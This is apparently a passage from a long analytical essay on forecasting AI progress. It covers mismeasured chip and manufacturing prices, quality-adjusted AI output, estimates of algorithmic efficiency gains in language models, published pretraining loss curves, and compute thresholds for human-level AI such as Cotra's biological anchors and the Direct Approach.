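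*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) presents several kinds of evidence that chips improved more slowly after the 1990s, and none of the estimates above implies otherwise. Single-task benchmark scores for Intel's desktop chips rose by about 60% a year from 1995 to 2000, by a third a year from 2000 to 2004, and by only 17% to 25% a year from 2005 to 2016. Intel introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every two years until 2014, but the next one took about five years. Prices of memory chips, which several companies make, fell at half their earlier pace or less between 2011 and 2016. These prices are useful evidence because they do not depend on Intel's price lists.

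Flamm also built a hedonic index from Intel's list prices and many technical features. It fell by about 50% a year between late 2001 and early 2004 and by 3.5% a year between late 2010 and mid-2014. Byrne and colleagues found a much steeper decline, which he attributes to the features they left out. To show how large this error can be, he simulated a market in which quality-adjusted prices fell by $10. A regression that controlled only for speed gave an estimated fall of $75.

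Flamm's case for a slowdown is stronger than his estimate of its size, though, because his 3.5% probably leaves out some of the improvement. His regression gives each family of chip designs its own price level, so it doesn't count the better value of a new design as a fall in price. It also gives old chips with unchanged list prices as much weight as new ones, even if few people still buy them.

Even a large error in chip prices has little effect on real GDP. Most chips are inputs to other products, and GDP counts only final goods. If statisticians raise the real output of a chip factory elevenfold, they must also raise the real inputs of the computer maker that buys its chips, and the two changes cancel. Byrne and colleagues expected their index to leave real GDP growth almost unchanged, apart from a small effect through trade. The correction shifts credit for progress from computer makers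 to chip makers.

The BLS has since acted on part of the criticism. It began using hedonic regression for desktop microprocessors with its January 2018 data, as it announced in *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018). It also excludes chips more than 15 months old. But the BLS does not revise earlier years when it changes a method, so anyone who fits a trend to the official series may mistake the new method for a change in technology.

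### Manufacturing productivity

If producer price indexes also miss quality improvements in other industries, measured productivity there will be too low. Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by 1.2% a year from 1987 to 2009 but did not grow from 2009 to 2023. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that official figures understate manufacturing productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. A 2026 revision lowered the estimate to 0.65 points.

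Their method compares consumer and producer price indexes for similar goods. The BLS applies hedonic adjustment to 36 of the 273 basic items in the CPI but to only three narrow product categories in the PPI, two of which it added after 2015. Between 1997 and 2023, consumer prices for televisions fell by 15.4% a year, while the producer-side index for audio and video equipment fell by 1.1% a year. Across all durable goods, the producer-side measure, which includes import prices, shows annual inflation 2.6 percentage points higher than the consumer measure.

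Turning a price gap into a productivity gap takes another step. If a factory's selling prices fall while the prices of its inputs stay the same, it must be getting more out of each input. In growth rates:

productivity growth = growth in input prices − growth in output prices

Productivity calculations weight each input's price by its share of costs. Suppose the price index for a factory's output overstates inflation by 2.6 points. That error alone would make the factory's productivity growth look 2.6 points too low, but if half of its costs are manufactured inputs whose prices carry the same error, 1.3 points cancel and 1.3 remain. Atalay and colleagues made this calculation industry by industry, using tables of which industries buy from which. They found that productivity growth was understated by 1.4 points a year for durable goods, including 5.5 points for computers and electronics, and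 by 0.35 points for nondurable goods. Outside manufacturing it was slightly overstated, because those industries buy equipment that is better than the statistics record.

The calculation assumes that the consumer indexes are right. Atalay and colleagues acknowledge that these indexes might exaggerate quality gains, though the few detailed studies of individual products point to errors in the producer indexes. Varying their other assumptions gave estimates between 0.44 and 0.85 points. With their main correction, manufacturing productivity growth slowed from 2.0% a year between 1997 and 2009 to 0.5% a year between 2009 and 2023, whereas in the uncorrected data it stopped.

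### Whether missing quality explains slow growth

Kurzweil also used economic statistics as evidence of accelerating progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that productivity figures were rising but still greatly understated the real gains because they left out most improvements in quality. For example, he said that a $1,000 computer counted as the same amount of output as a $1,000 computer from ten years earlier, even though it did far more.

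He was partly right, as the evidence on chips and televisions shows, but computers were a poor example because official statisticians adjust their prices for quality more thoroughly than those of almost any other product. Economists had estimated quality-adjusted computer prices since the 1960s, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics began hedonic research on them in 1987. Studies of mainframes and personal computers from 1951 to 1988 found prices falling by 21% to 30% a year.

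His argument became more important after about 2004, when US productivity growth slowed. The slowdown might be an illusion if the statistics were missing more and more quality improvement, but an error of constant size cannot create a slowdown. Suppose official figures always understate growth by half a point. If true growth drops from 3% to 1.5%, measured growth drops from 2.5% to 1%, and the slowdown is 1.5 points in both cases. The error would have to grow by 1.5 points to account for the whole slowdown.

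Two studies tested whether measurement errors explain the US productivity slowdown: *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* by Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), and *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* by Syverson (2017). Both concluded that the errors are real but too small to explain it. The errors also don't match the pattern across countries, since productivity did not slow most where unmeasured quality improvements should have mattered most. Later work by Atalay and colleagues is consistent with this, finding a slightly larger error in manufacturing before 2009 than after. Computers and electronics, where the error is greatest, also shrank from 12.3% of manufacturing output in 2000 to 5.5% in 2023, so errors in measuring their quality now lower the total by less.

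Kurzweil's argument therefore gives a reason to think that growth has been higher than measured, and that people are better off as a result, but no good reason to think that technological progress sped up while measured growth slowed.

### Adjusting AI output for quality

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, accept that conclusion for computers and the internet but think AI could be different. Earlier technology made workers more productive, so human time and attention limited its effects. AI may eventually replace workers, which would remove that limit. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia and also works at the Anthropic Institute.

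They estimate that quality-adjusted AI output in the United States grew by 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025. To estimate spending, they convert the electricity that data centers use into hours of work by each type of chip, then multiply those hours by rental prices. They assume that half of the computing goes to inference (running finished models for users) and half to training and research. The table shows how they calculate the 2025 figure.

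| Quantity | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 2.4x |
| Physical computing | 3.1x |
| Inference output, adjusted for quality | 38.5x |
| Training output, adjusted for quality | 8.9x |
| Average of inference and training | 23.7x, or +2,271% |

Korinek and McKelvey explicitly include software progress in the training half of their calculation. They take a published estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by about two thirds a year, a gain of about 2.8x, and multiply the growth in physical computing by that gain.

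The price index for the inference half includes software progress. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest token price at each level of benchmark performance. These prices fell by about 97% a year. Models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, so the price of a given result fell by 94% a year, to about a sixteenth. Dividing spending by this index gives the 38.5x figure.

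The figures therefore imply that output per unit of physical computing rose about 12-fold in inference but only 2.8-fold in training. Some of the difference may be real, since smaller models now match older, larger ones. Some may come from competition, because token prices also fall when companies accept lower margins, and Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins changed little. If inference had improved only as fast as training, total growth in 2025 would have been 788%. With no software gains in training or inference, it would have been 214%.

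The result also depends on the averaging formula. Korinek and McKelvey take a simple average of the two growth rates, which gives great weight to the faster one. The Fisher formula, which they use elsewhere in the paper and which the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses for GDP, would give about 1,750%. All these figures are extraordinary by the standards of economic statistics, but they differ so much that a forecaster should not treat 2,000% as a measured constant.

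It is harder to tell whether 38 times as much inference output is worth 38 times as much to its users. The economics blog Conversable Economist points out that extra speed and power may matter a great deal up to some level and much less beyond it. Prices allow a rough estimate. Suppose users bought one unit of AI output at $1 in the first year and 38.5 units at about 6 cents each in the next. They had not thought the extra 37.5 units worth buying at $1, so if their needs stayed the same, each extra unit is worth between 6 cents and $1 to them, and together the extra units are worth between $2.40 and $37.50. Quality-adjusted growth of nearly 3,800% corresponds to the top of that range, where every new use of AI is as valuable as the first.

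People use the cheaper output for less important tasks, so the true figure is probably well below the upper limit. That limit is also less certain because demand grew as more people adopted AI and found new uses for it. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and do not claim that errors in measuring AI noticeably distort GDP today.

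Like Intel's chips, much of AI's output is an input to other products, so it adds to GDP only if it makes the final products better or more plentiful. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed through to final products, they would have added about 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They present this as an upper bound.

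## Measuring progress in software

Korinek and McKelvey's results depended heavily on how fast AI software improves, and for training they borrowed an estimate of 2.8-fold a year. Software progress here means growth in algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. To measure it, researchers pick a level of performance and compare how much compute it took to reach in different years. If one model needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a test score and another needed only 10²⁴ two years later, efficiency rose tenfold over that period, or about 3.2-fold a year.

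Some researchers give the rate as a halving time, which is how long the required compute takes to fall by half:

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

A halving time of eight months means that efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year. Errors in this rate compound, as they do with hardware. Over five years, efficiency grows 243-fold at 3x a year but almost 7,800-fold at 6x.

Katja Grace surveyed measurements of this kind in 2013, before large language models existed. She covered six domains: logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimization problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Rates varied widely, from 5% to 15% a year for satisfiability programs in competitions to a yearly doubling in speed for some optimization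 software. Grace warned that the optimization problem had attracted attention because progress on it was so fast, and that satisfiability programs also looked better on problems that researchers had chosen after the fact. A forecaster should therefore choose a task before looking at how much performance on it has improved.

### Estimates for language models

The best-known estimate for language models comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and other researchers, many of them at Epoch AI. They collected more than 200 results from models released between 2012 and 2023, each measuring how well a model predicted standard passages of text. They then fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its year of release, and attributed the effect of the year to better algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight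 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval means the compute needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year.

Developers were using more compute and better algorithms at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate them by looking at models that differ only in compute. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

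capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average value of k was 0.168. With this value, b can be calculated for any model from its capability and training compute. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

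The first two generations imply gains of 5x and 4x a year, but the third, LLaMA 3.1, implies 20x. Its larger versions gained relatively little from their extra compute, so the equation attributes more of the progress elsewhere to algorithms. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Because each generation has only four models, their full range is wide, from 1x to 50x a year.

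*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2026) measures the cost of running models rather than training them. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of reaching a given score in science, mathematics or programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

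Some of that fall came from thinner profit margins and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided by Rahman's figure for hardware progress, about 1.3x a year, to remove the effect of cheaper chips. That left about 3x a year for algorithmic progress. With Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49x, the same data would give about 2.6x.

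A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a far higher rate. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. At 60x a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using less than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP one year later.

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Compute counted | Gain per year |
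|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Error in predicting standard texts | Training | 2.8x (1.8x to 5.3x) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on many tests | Training | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2026 | Score on one test at a time | Running | About 3x |
| LessWrong post on catch-up | A capability that an earlier model reached | Training | About 60x |

The choice among these rates can change a forecast's conclusion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modeled whether AI that improves AI software could keep accelerating progress without any more chips or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. That share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

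### Why the estimates disagree

Catch-up estimates are high partly because they may start from inefficient models. A critic of the LessWrong post objected that its result came mainly from Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many observers believe that Meta and xAI used enormous amounts of compute on these models to make up for inefficient algorithms. When a more efficient company matches such a model, the drop in compute looks like a year of progress, although some of the gap between the companies was there from the beginning. In the discussion under the post, removing two data points lowered the estimate from about 58x to 44x, still far above the other estimates.

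The rate of progress also depends on the level of performance. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. Forecasting how soon many companies will be able to afford an existing capability requires a catch-up rate. But the first developer to build human-level AI will have no earlier model to catch up with, so the date depends on how fast the best algorithms improve. When Ho and colleagues tracked the most efficient models at each date, rather than the most capable, they estimated progress of 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

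Training and running costs can also move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model on much more data than usual, which costs more than training a larger model of equal ability but makes each answer cheaper. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) notes that leading models are trained on up to 100 times the amount of data that would make the best use of training compute. Counting only training compute makes these models look wasteful because it leaves out the savings from running them.

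This may account for part of the advantage that the AI company Magic reports over other developers. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (Magic, 2026) reports that Magic's model matches the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less training compute. At 2.8x a year, software progress would take almost four years to produce a gap that large, but this gap is between two companies in the same year. The ratio varies with the text used for the comparison, from 45 for research papers and 48 for private code to 127 for mathematical reasoning.

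Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, get higher scores partly by using more compute for each answer. An estimate that includes only training compute wrongly counts the whole gain as better software. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress on the science test was associated with higher spending per run. The cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell.

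Distillation, or training a small model on a larger model's output, can also make software progress look faster. The small model acquires abilities that took far more compute to develop than its own training run used, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress, which makes sense when measuring running costs because the user pays only for the small model.

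Most estimates also count gains from better training data as algorithmic progress. To separate the two, Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data raised efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold, or 1.9x a year, compared with 1.24x a year from recipes alone.

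These rates are lower than the others, but they come from models about a million times smaller than the leading ones. Patel and Han expect careful selection of data to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost everything. They also point out that much research on model design has made larger training runs possible by preventing failures or saving memory. An experiment on small models measures little of this benefit.

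Experiments published in 2025 by Hans Gundlach and other researchers support this view. Earlier work implied that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time to see how much each contributed, and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other innovations from published studies brought the total to less than 100-fold, or at most 1.5x a year.

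Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, which processes many tokens at once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which summarizes this work, explains that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. The other large contribution was a correction in 2022 to the balance between model size and training data. When the researchers extrapolated these effects to the largest models, they could account for a gain of about 7,000-fold, or 2.2x a year, though a developer who had stayed with small models would have seen very little of it.

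Gains that depend on scale are a problem for anyone who expects software to keep improving after compute stops growing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company trained the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones could match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks this overestimate is small for companies that measure their progress every few months, because compute grows little in that time. It is much larger for a comparison across a decade, such as the one from 2012 to 2023.

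### The published loss curves

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge software progress at the leading companies from test scores and guesses about compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) then gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

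OpenAI tested its models on part of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, or 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

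The forecast depends heavily on which line is used. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. OpenAI would enter that range in two and a half months at the recent pace, or in almost a year and a half at the earlier pace.

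The faster pace may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it fixed the problem, two years of research took effect at once. In that case, the steep trend shows OpenAI catching up to where it would otherwise have been, and extrapolating from it would be a mistake.

Anthropic's data give this explanation some support. Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The table shows rates calculated from the values listed in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

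| Period | Models compared | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| April to November 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased model | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

Anthropic's rate roughly doubled after April 2026 if we count the unreleased model, far less than OpenAI's sevenfold increase. The levels of the two companies' curves are not comparable, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens.

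The measurements themselves may also be flawed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in OpenAI's curve is an artifact, which thezvi considers possible but unlikely. It also reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for this.

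Loss also doesn't measure the effects of anything done after pretraining. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss, 0.904, but o1 scores 15 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it on the index. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4 and late 2025. Most of its gains in that period came from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining that rewards a model for good answers.

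Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress in open-weight models is not reflected in their pretraining loss. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he measured the loss of the underlying pretrained model, then predicted the finished model's capability score from that loss and its release date. Between two models with the same loss, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. Scores of the best open-weight models rose 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress would have continued at a fixed loss, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

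Ivanov's result barely changed when he measured loss on web pages instead of code, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve reflects only a greater emphasis on programming. He is unsure whether the 52% applies to the leading closed models. The figure may also reflect more than better algorithms, since developers may have used more compute for reinforcement learning and longer answers over those 18 months.

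Neither company's curve shows how fast algorithmic efficiency improved, because a bigger training run also lowers the loss, as a better algorithm does. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

### When compute estimates are too high

Anthropic has released a little of that missing information. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases much less. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. In a reply to the Shortform, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing 3 ×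 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models, some of which now appear to have used less than a third of that.

These errors affect estimates of software progress in a predictable way. If a model reached its capability with less compute than people thought, its algorithms must be better than they thought. Suppose a forecaster compares two leading models released two years apart and calculates a 36-fold gain in efficiency, or 6x a year. What happens to that rate depends on which model's compute was overestimated:

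| Compute estimate three times too high for | True gain over two years | True gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| The later model only | 108-fold | 10.4x |
| Both models | 36-fold | 6x |
| The earlier model only | 12-fold | 3.5x |

If the estimates became less accurate as companies grew more secretive, which seems likely, software progress at the frontier has been faster than measured. The 6x figure from Ho and colleagues could have this bias, but the disclosure covers models from 2026 and their data end in 2025, so it doesn't show how large the bias would be. Their value of k probably isn't affected, because Meta published the details needed to calculate LLaMA's training compute.

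Overestimating a frontier model's training compute usually leads to overestimates of catch-up progress. Suppose an open-weight model known to have used 10²⁵ FLOP in training matches a Claude model a year after its release. If outsiders think the Claude model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they will calculate a 30-fold gain, but if it really took 10²⁶, the gain was only 10-fold. The disclosure is therefore a reason to raise estimates of frontier progress and lower estimates of how fast others catch up.

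The correction changes how much of the growth is attributed to compute and how much to software, but not their combined effect. If training compute seemed to grow 5x a year and efficiency 6x, effective compute, the product of the two, grew 30x. In the first row of the table, true compute growth was 2.9x a year and efficiency growth was 10.4x, so the product is still 30x. Software's share of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, rises from 53% to 69%. This fits Kaplan's statement that algorithms dominated, and it makes a forecast less sensitive to a slowdown in the growth of training runs.

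A shortage of chips could still slow software progress, because researchers use large amounts of compute to find better algorithms. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies also need it to run experiments and generate training data. Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained some Claude models partly on the output of larger ones. If so, the low compute totals for those models make the whole process look more efficient than it was.

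Other companies may not have made the same gains. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But Anthropic cannot see its competitors' figures, so outsiders still cannot check whether Anthropic's rate of progress is typical.

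## Setting a threshold for human-level AI and calculating a date

A forecaster who has growth rates for hardware and software still needs the level of compute at which human-level AI becomes possible. Nobody has built such a system, so forecasters estimate the level indirectly. Early forecasters estimated how fast the human brain computes, in operations per second. More recent ones estimate the total number of operations needed to train a system with human abilities, either from biology or from the measured relation between compute and prediction error.

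### Matching the speed of the brain

Moravec started from the retina because neuroscientists understand it better than most of the nervous system. About a million nerve fibers leave it, each reporting edges or movement in one patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. In his 1998 paper, Moravec turned this into an estimate for the whole brain in two steps:

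1. A million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina.
2. 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The second step is much shakier than the first. In the 1980s, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons. He switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain are generally larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold. With the neuron counts in the 1998 paper (100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain), scaling by neurons would give only 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure.

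Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. The chips in Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, were equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS machine, about a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain applied only about a thirtieth of its computing power effectively to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if it were 1/3,000, the same match would support a brain estimate a hundred times higher.

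In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil set a higher threshold of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of what it would take to reproduce the function of every brain region. For a simulation that also captures how each neuron and connection behaves, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² signals per second and 10³ calculations per signal to get 10¹⁹ calculations per second. On his growth curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2023 and 10¹⁹ in about 2031. The gap is only about eight years because his curve keeps getting steeper. At Epoch AI's steady growth rate of 1.49-fold a year, it would be 17 years.

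Other estimates depend just as much on how closely the machine has to copy the brain. For Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their figures as 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² if the emulation includes the cells' electrical behavior and 10²⁵ if it includes their metabolism. Sandberg and Bostrom expected ordinary computers costing $1 million to reach these levels in 2042, 2068 and 2087. The lower figures are more relevant to human-level AI, because a machine can do the same work as a person without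 imitating each cell.

None of these figures includes the effort of finding the right program. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's advisor, believed in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Kurzweil said in Edge's *The Singularity* that the arrival of brain-scale hardware was widely accepted, but that the arrival of the software was more controversial. Moravec expected robots to get their skills from training on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones they carried, but his date depended only on the price of the computer in the robot.

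### Estimating training compute from biology

Modern AI developers create the program by training a neural network, so the compute needed for training is a more natural threshold. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She considered six possible answers, which she called biological anchors.

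The lifetime anchor is the computing that a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought this was far too low, because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Children may also inherit a head start from evolution, such as a feel for faces or language. She therefore raised the estimate by a factor of about 1,000.

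Even then, it implied a fair chance that someone could have trained transformative AI with less compute than AlphaStar, which took 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Companies would gladly have paid that much for it, so Cotra ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted values up to 10²⁷.

At the other extreme, the evolution anchor is all the computing that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, or 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The main objection is that evolution was wasteful. Ecological niches determined how many animals lived, even if a smaller population would have evolved intelligence just as well, and luck often decided which animals survived. By this measure, AlphaStar's whole training run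 amounts to less than a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

Cotra gave most weight to three neural network anchors, which start from the brain's speed. She assumed that the model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP to do what a person does in a second, ten times her estimate for the brain, and would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She then calculated

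training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters. The length of an example, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It may be about a second for predicting the next word and months for mastering new skills. With 30 seconds per example and, for simplicity, one example per parameter, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × (3 × 10¹⁴), or about 10³² FLOP. Examples a thousand times longer would need a thousand times as much compute. Cotra considered any horizon length from one second to several years plausible, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

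For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-like speed but assumed training examples lasting years and only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. Such a model would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, compared with 1 to 100 for ordinary networks, and nobody knew how to design one. She also pointed out that mice have genomes of about the same size. If genome size determined the cost of training, a model that learned video games as quickly as a person would have cost only about $2 million, but attempts to build one had failed.

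The table combines Cotra's weights with the median for each anchor as Epoch AI summarized them.

| Anchor | What determines the compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
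| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

Training a mind can take far more computation than running one. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, would need about a trillion years to do the training in the medium-horizon row.

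The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, probably before the 2050s. Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions about AI development that Cotra's report explicitly did not make. Cotra's figures are more defensible as a cautious estimate of the computation needed to train one large model than as a description of how someone will build transformative AI. If there are methods that need less computation, the median date from her model is too late to be a best guess.

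### An upper bound from scaling laws

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a threshold that needs no estimate of the brain. Their method, the Direct Approach, asks how much compute it would take to train a language model whose work an expert could not tell from a person's. The starting point is a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

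loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms add up to the excess loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the true pattern of human writing. The excess loss also measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell whether a machine wrote the text.

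Suppose the model's output has to pass as human for 20,000 tokens, several times the length of a typical scientific paper. Epoch AI estimates that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, so an ideal judge should need about 380 tokens. If the judge has to reach odds of ten to one to distinguish the model's text from a human's, it needs ln(10), or about 2.3 units of evidence, so the excess loss can be at most 2.3 ÷ 380, or about 0.006 per token. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. With Epoch AI's central values for A and B, the model that meets this target with the least compute has about 7 × 10¹⁴ parameters and needs about 6 × 10³³ FLOP.

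That is close to Cotra's medium-horizon figure, but the agreement means little because the result is so sensitive to the length of text. Multiplying the length by ten multiplies the compute by about 3 million:

| Text that must pass as human | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 20,000 tokens | 6 × 10³³ FLOP |
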